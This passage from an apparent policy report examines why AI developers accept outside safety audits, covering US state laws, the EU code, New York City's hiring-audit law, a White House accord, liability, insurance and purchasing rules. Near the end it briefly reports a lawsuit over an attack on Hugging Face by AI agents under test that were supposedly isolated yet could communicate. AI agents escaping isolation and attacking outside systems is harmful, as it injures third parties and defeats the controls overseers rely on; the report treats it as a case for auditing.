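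A written agreement could state what employees may tell an auditor and let the auditor contact them without going through their managers. It would also help a company that had dismissed someone for a good reason, because an outside body could compare what the employee had shared with what the agreement allowed.

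## What makes developers accept audits

A developer that lets auditors read its records and question its staff gives up some control, and the audit may bring bad news. A company that cares only about money will accept an audit if

pF + H + I + S > C,

where *C* is everything the audit costs the company. On the other side, *p* is the chance of a penalty for refusing, *F* is the size of the penalty, *H* is the saving in expected damages, *I* is the saving on insurance, and *S* is the extra profit from customers who insist on an audit. The estimate by Brundage and colleagues for an AAL-2 audit, $1 million or more, is a reasonable lower figure for *C*, though delays and exposed secrets could cost a company far more.

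### Legal duties

No US law yet requires an AI developer to have an outside safety audit, although Illinois will from 2028.

| Rule | When it applies | Outside check | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Developers describe their use of third parties | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
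| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 | An optional code asks for outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | Outside auditor or evaluator | None |

The three state laws put their main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All three are about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon.

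In California, these companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. When a company releases a new model, it must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part, though it can apparently comply by saying they took no part. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that an earlier draft required yearly audits, but only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

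The amended New York act (New York State Senate, 2026) has almost the same provisions on third parties. It too lost an audit requirement before it was finalized, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Both laws can still make a promise binding, because the state can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a company writes yearly outside audits into its framework, it has to have them done. It can later remove that commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

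The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on site without taking notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

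The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which largely means whether it has followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the law, points out this weakness in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A company could promise four precautions and take all four, and its model could still be dangerous. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. The two complaints are in tension, because checking a company only against its own framework leaves the auditor fewer judgements to make.

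The fines are small for companies of this size. If a developer expects Illinois to fine it half the time, the expected first fine is at most $500,000, less than the lowest estimate for an AAL-2 audit. At the $3 million maximum for later fines, refusing would cost more than such an audit. Most large companies also have other reasons to obey the law, and an audit of compliance alone may cost less than an AAL-2 audit.

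The EU's rules reach more models than the American ones. The strictest duties on general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The AI Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but lets them do the testing themselves.

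The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) asks for more. Companies that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). These evaluators should be able to see a model's internal signals and written reasoning, and to test the version with the fewest safeguards. This access is closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but it covers a model rather than the whole company.

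Under the code, a signatory can go without outside evaluators if its model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if it can't find any evaluators after a reasonable effort. The second exception could apply often, because the field has only a few hundred specialists. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that they comply with the Act. The possible fine is 3% of revenue, or $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion, which is much larger than in the American states.

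### New York City's hiring law

An audit law can have very little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use software to screen job applicants or employees to have an independent auditor check it every year for race and sex bias, and to publish the results. The city began to enforce the law in July 2023.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and the legally required notices to applicants from 13.

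The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs was exempt, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement. An employer that leaves the final choice to a manager can argue that its tool does neither. It doesn't have to disclose this conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law.

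The published audits may also overrepresent good results. They report an impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the software selects divided by the share of the most-selected group. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Nearly all the audits the students found had ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't cover it.

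Weak enforcement made this worse. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. State auditors who examined the same companies found at least 17 possible violations.

The state laws on advanced AI leave less room for this because they determine which developers are covered by revenue and computing power, which are easier to define than "substantial" assistance. Large developers must also file a statement with the authorities in New York and Illinois, and New York will publish a list of those that have filed. Once Illinois requires audits, a large developer that publishes no report will be visibly breaking the law. Developers can still largely decide what their frameworks promise, so those that want to avoid a demanding audit are more likely to write a weak framework than to publish no report.

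### Promises to the White House

Six companies have promised to hire auditors sooner than any law requires. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the accord is voluntary. It has four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee.

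The accord had no dates until a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee review compliance by the same day. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they might use, and hiring an auditor takes much less time than completing an audit.

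Under the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an outside auditor is to assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". The text does not specify how much the auditor may see or who chooses the auditor. A company could keep this promise with a short review of weak controls.

President Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. A company that misses a date breaks a promise but not a law. But California forbids developers to make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed an auditor's approval could face a penalty there.

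The accord itself says that it may make sense to turn these promised steps into law. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government keeps the power to check and enforce, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

### Liability

Courts can give companies a financial reason to make their systems safer without ordering audits. On Into AI Safety, McGregor argues that the worst arrangement is one in which nobody knows who will bear a risk. If the organisations that make the decisions have to pay for harm, they have both a reason to prevent it and the power to do so. He criticises US lawmakers for removing liability that companies could have responded to. His example is Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, though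 he accepts that it has also done a lot of good.

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. It prevents $4 million of harm on average, so it is worth having. A developer that would have to pay for the whole accident will install it. But if victims can prove their case only 40% of the time, the safeguard saves the developer $1.6 million on average, and the developer won't install it.

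Audits could help victims prove their case, because an auditor's report may show that the developer knew about a fault. That would strengthen the incentive to install the safeguard, but it also gives the developer a reason to avoid the audit. In the inequality, *H* is positive if the developer expects the audit to show that it was careful, or to find faults it will then fix. *H* can be negative if the developer expects the audit to produce evidence against it.

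California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show how strong this pressure is. On 16 November 2026, the state sued over the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state claims that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without safeguards, and that the attack was a foreseeable result. A court still has to decide whether these allegations are true and whether they make OpenAI liable.

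An audit before the test might have found that supposedly isolated agents could communicate. OpenAI could then have fixed the problem, which might have prevented the attack. If it had ignored the warning, the state would have a much easier case. If METR's published findings about the attack help the state in court, other developers may be slower to let outside investigators in.

The lawsuit also shows that liability can help people who never buy the product, for whom market pressure does little. But liability deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay.

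Auditors can be liable too. McGregor says a financial auditor who approves accounts without checking them faces enormous claims, and that the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron more or less put its auditor out of business. He thinks the threat of such claims works adequately in finance, despite some failures. It would be weaker for AI at first. Without agreed standards, a court would struggle to distinguish a negligent audit from an honest mistake, and a small non-profit auditor couldn't pay the damages if it missed a risk that led to a disaster. If the threat were much stronger, few people would want to become auditors.

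Brundage and colleagues recommend limited legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice. They warn against protection so broad that nobody is liable for harm.

### Insurance

An insurer can charge a careless company more before anyone gets hurt. But many insurers would rather not cover AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission from US regulators to exclude AI from some policies. McGregor welcomed the trend because a company without cover has to bear the risk itself.

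Insurers have few past claims to learn from, and they find it hard to tell why a model fails. They also fear having to pay many claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay $100 million a year on average, and almost always between $70 million and $130 million. Suppose instead that all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that one fault harms them all. The average cost is still $100 million, but in a year when the fault occurs, the insurer owes $10 billion.

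Audits could help insurers price the ordinary risks. Suppose half of all developers are careful, with a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million claim, and the other half are careless, with a 5% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone at least $3 million a year. If an audit could reliably identify the careful developers, their premium could fall to $1 million. That $2 million saving would more than cover a $1 million audit, and companies that refused one would look careless.

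This works only if audit findings predict claims, which nobody can yet show. To show it, insurers would need to compare findings with losses across many companies over several years. They could do so fairly quickly for common problems, such as leaked customer data or agents that delete files.

They can't learn about catastrophes in this way. If six companies each operate for ten years without one, the yearly risk per company could still be anywhere from almost nothing to about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The fair price for $1 billion of cover could then be anything up to about $50 million a year. This calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, although the models would change greatly over the decade. Auditors can show that a company has sensible safeguards, but not how often those safeguards will fail in a situation that has never occurred.

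Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, whichever way they decide. They also want governments to buy advanced AI only from companies with insurance that explicitly covers those risks. If insurers then required an audit before selling that insurance, developers that wanted government contracts would have to agree to one.

### Purchasing rules

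A buyer can also make an audit a condition of the sale. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments do this when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. A developer that expected $20 million in profit from a contract would have a strong reason to accept a $1 million audit, even if no law required it. A company that refuses loses the sale immediately, without the government having to prove that anyone was harmed or spend years in court.

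Private buyers could follow. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) predicts that the Illinois law will change supplier contracts and the checks customers make. The law firm Hooper Lundy suggests that healthcare organisations could use the information to choose and monitor AI tools.

A hospital should read such an audit carefully, however, because the Illinois law covers catastrophic risks from a single incident. A chatbot that gives bad advice to thousands of patients, one at a time, could fall outside the audit. The hospital would have to ask for a different audit in its contract, but one hospital has little influence over a large developer. Several hospitals that agreed on the same terms would have more influence and could share the cost.

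Purchasing rules also work only when buyers can choose between models. If only one model can do the job, the buyer may drop the audit requirement. Buyers can waive their own rules more easily than companies can escape a law, and a government in a hurry has a strong reason to do so.

### Small firms, legal cover and developers outside the rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law. One reason could be that when everyone must be audited, rivals can't gain an advantage by skipping the expense. But fixed costs are a smaller burden for large companies. A $1 million audit would cost a company that earns $500 million 0.2% of its revenue, and one that earns $10 billion 0.01%. The largest developers could also hire the best auditors first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises companies to look for auditors early, because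 financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI specialists may lack audit experience or independence.

The $500 million threshold protects small companies from these costs, but California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that this may require new laws. A rule based on what a model can do would cover such developers, though it would be harder to apply than one based on revenue.

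After an accident, a company could also use a favourable audit report as legal proof that it had been careful. If courts accepted this without asking what the auditor had checked, the company's expected damages would fall even though its model was no safer, and it would have less reason to pay for safeguards beyond those in the audit. Courts should give little weight to an audit at AAL-1, in which the auditors mostly take the company's word. An Illinois audit also shouldn't protect a company from a claim that its framework was inadequate, because the auditor doesn't assess whether the framework is adequate.

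Some foreign developers may remain outside all of these arrangements. The White House accord has only American signatories. The state laws also apply to foreign companies whose models operate in those states, but a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or property in the United States. A foreign developer with revenue below $500 million would be exempt from the audit requirement.

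It is hardest to get developers to accept audits when anyone can download their models. They may have no contract with the people who use the models, so they lose no sale by refusing a careful buyer's request for an audit. Governments and companies can still refuse to use any model that no auditor has examined, wherever it comes from, but criminals will not demand an audit before using one.
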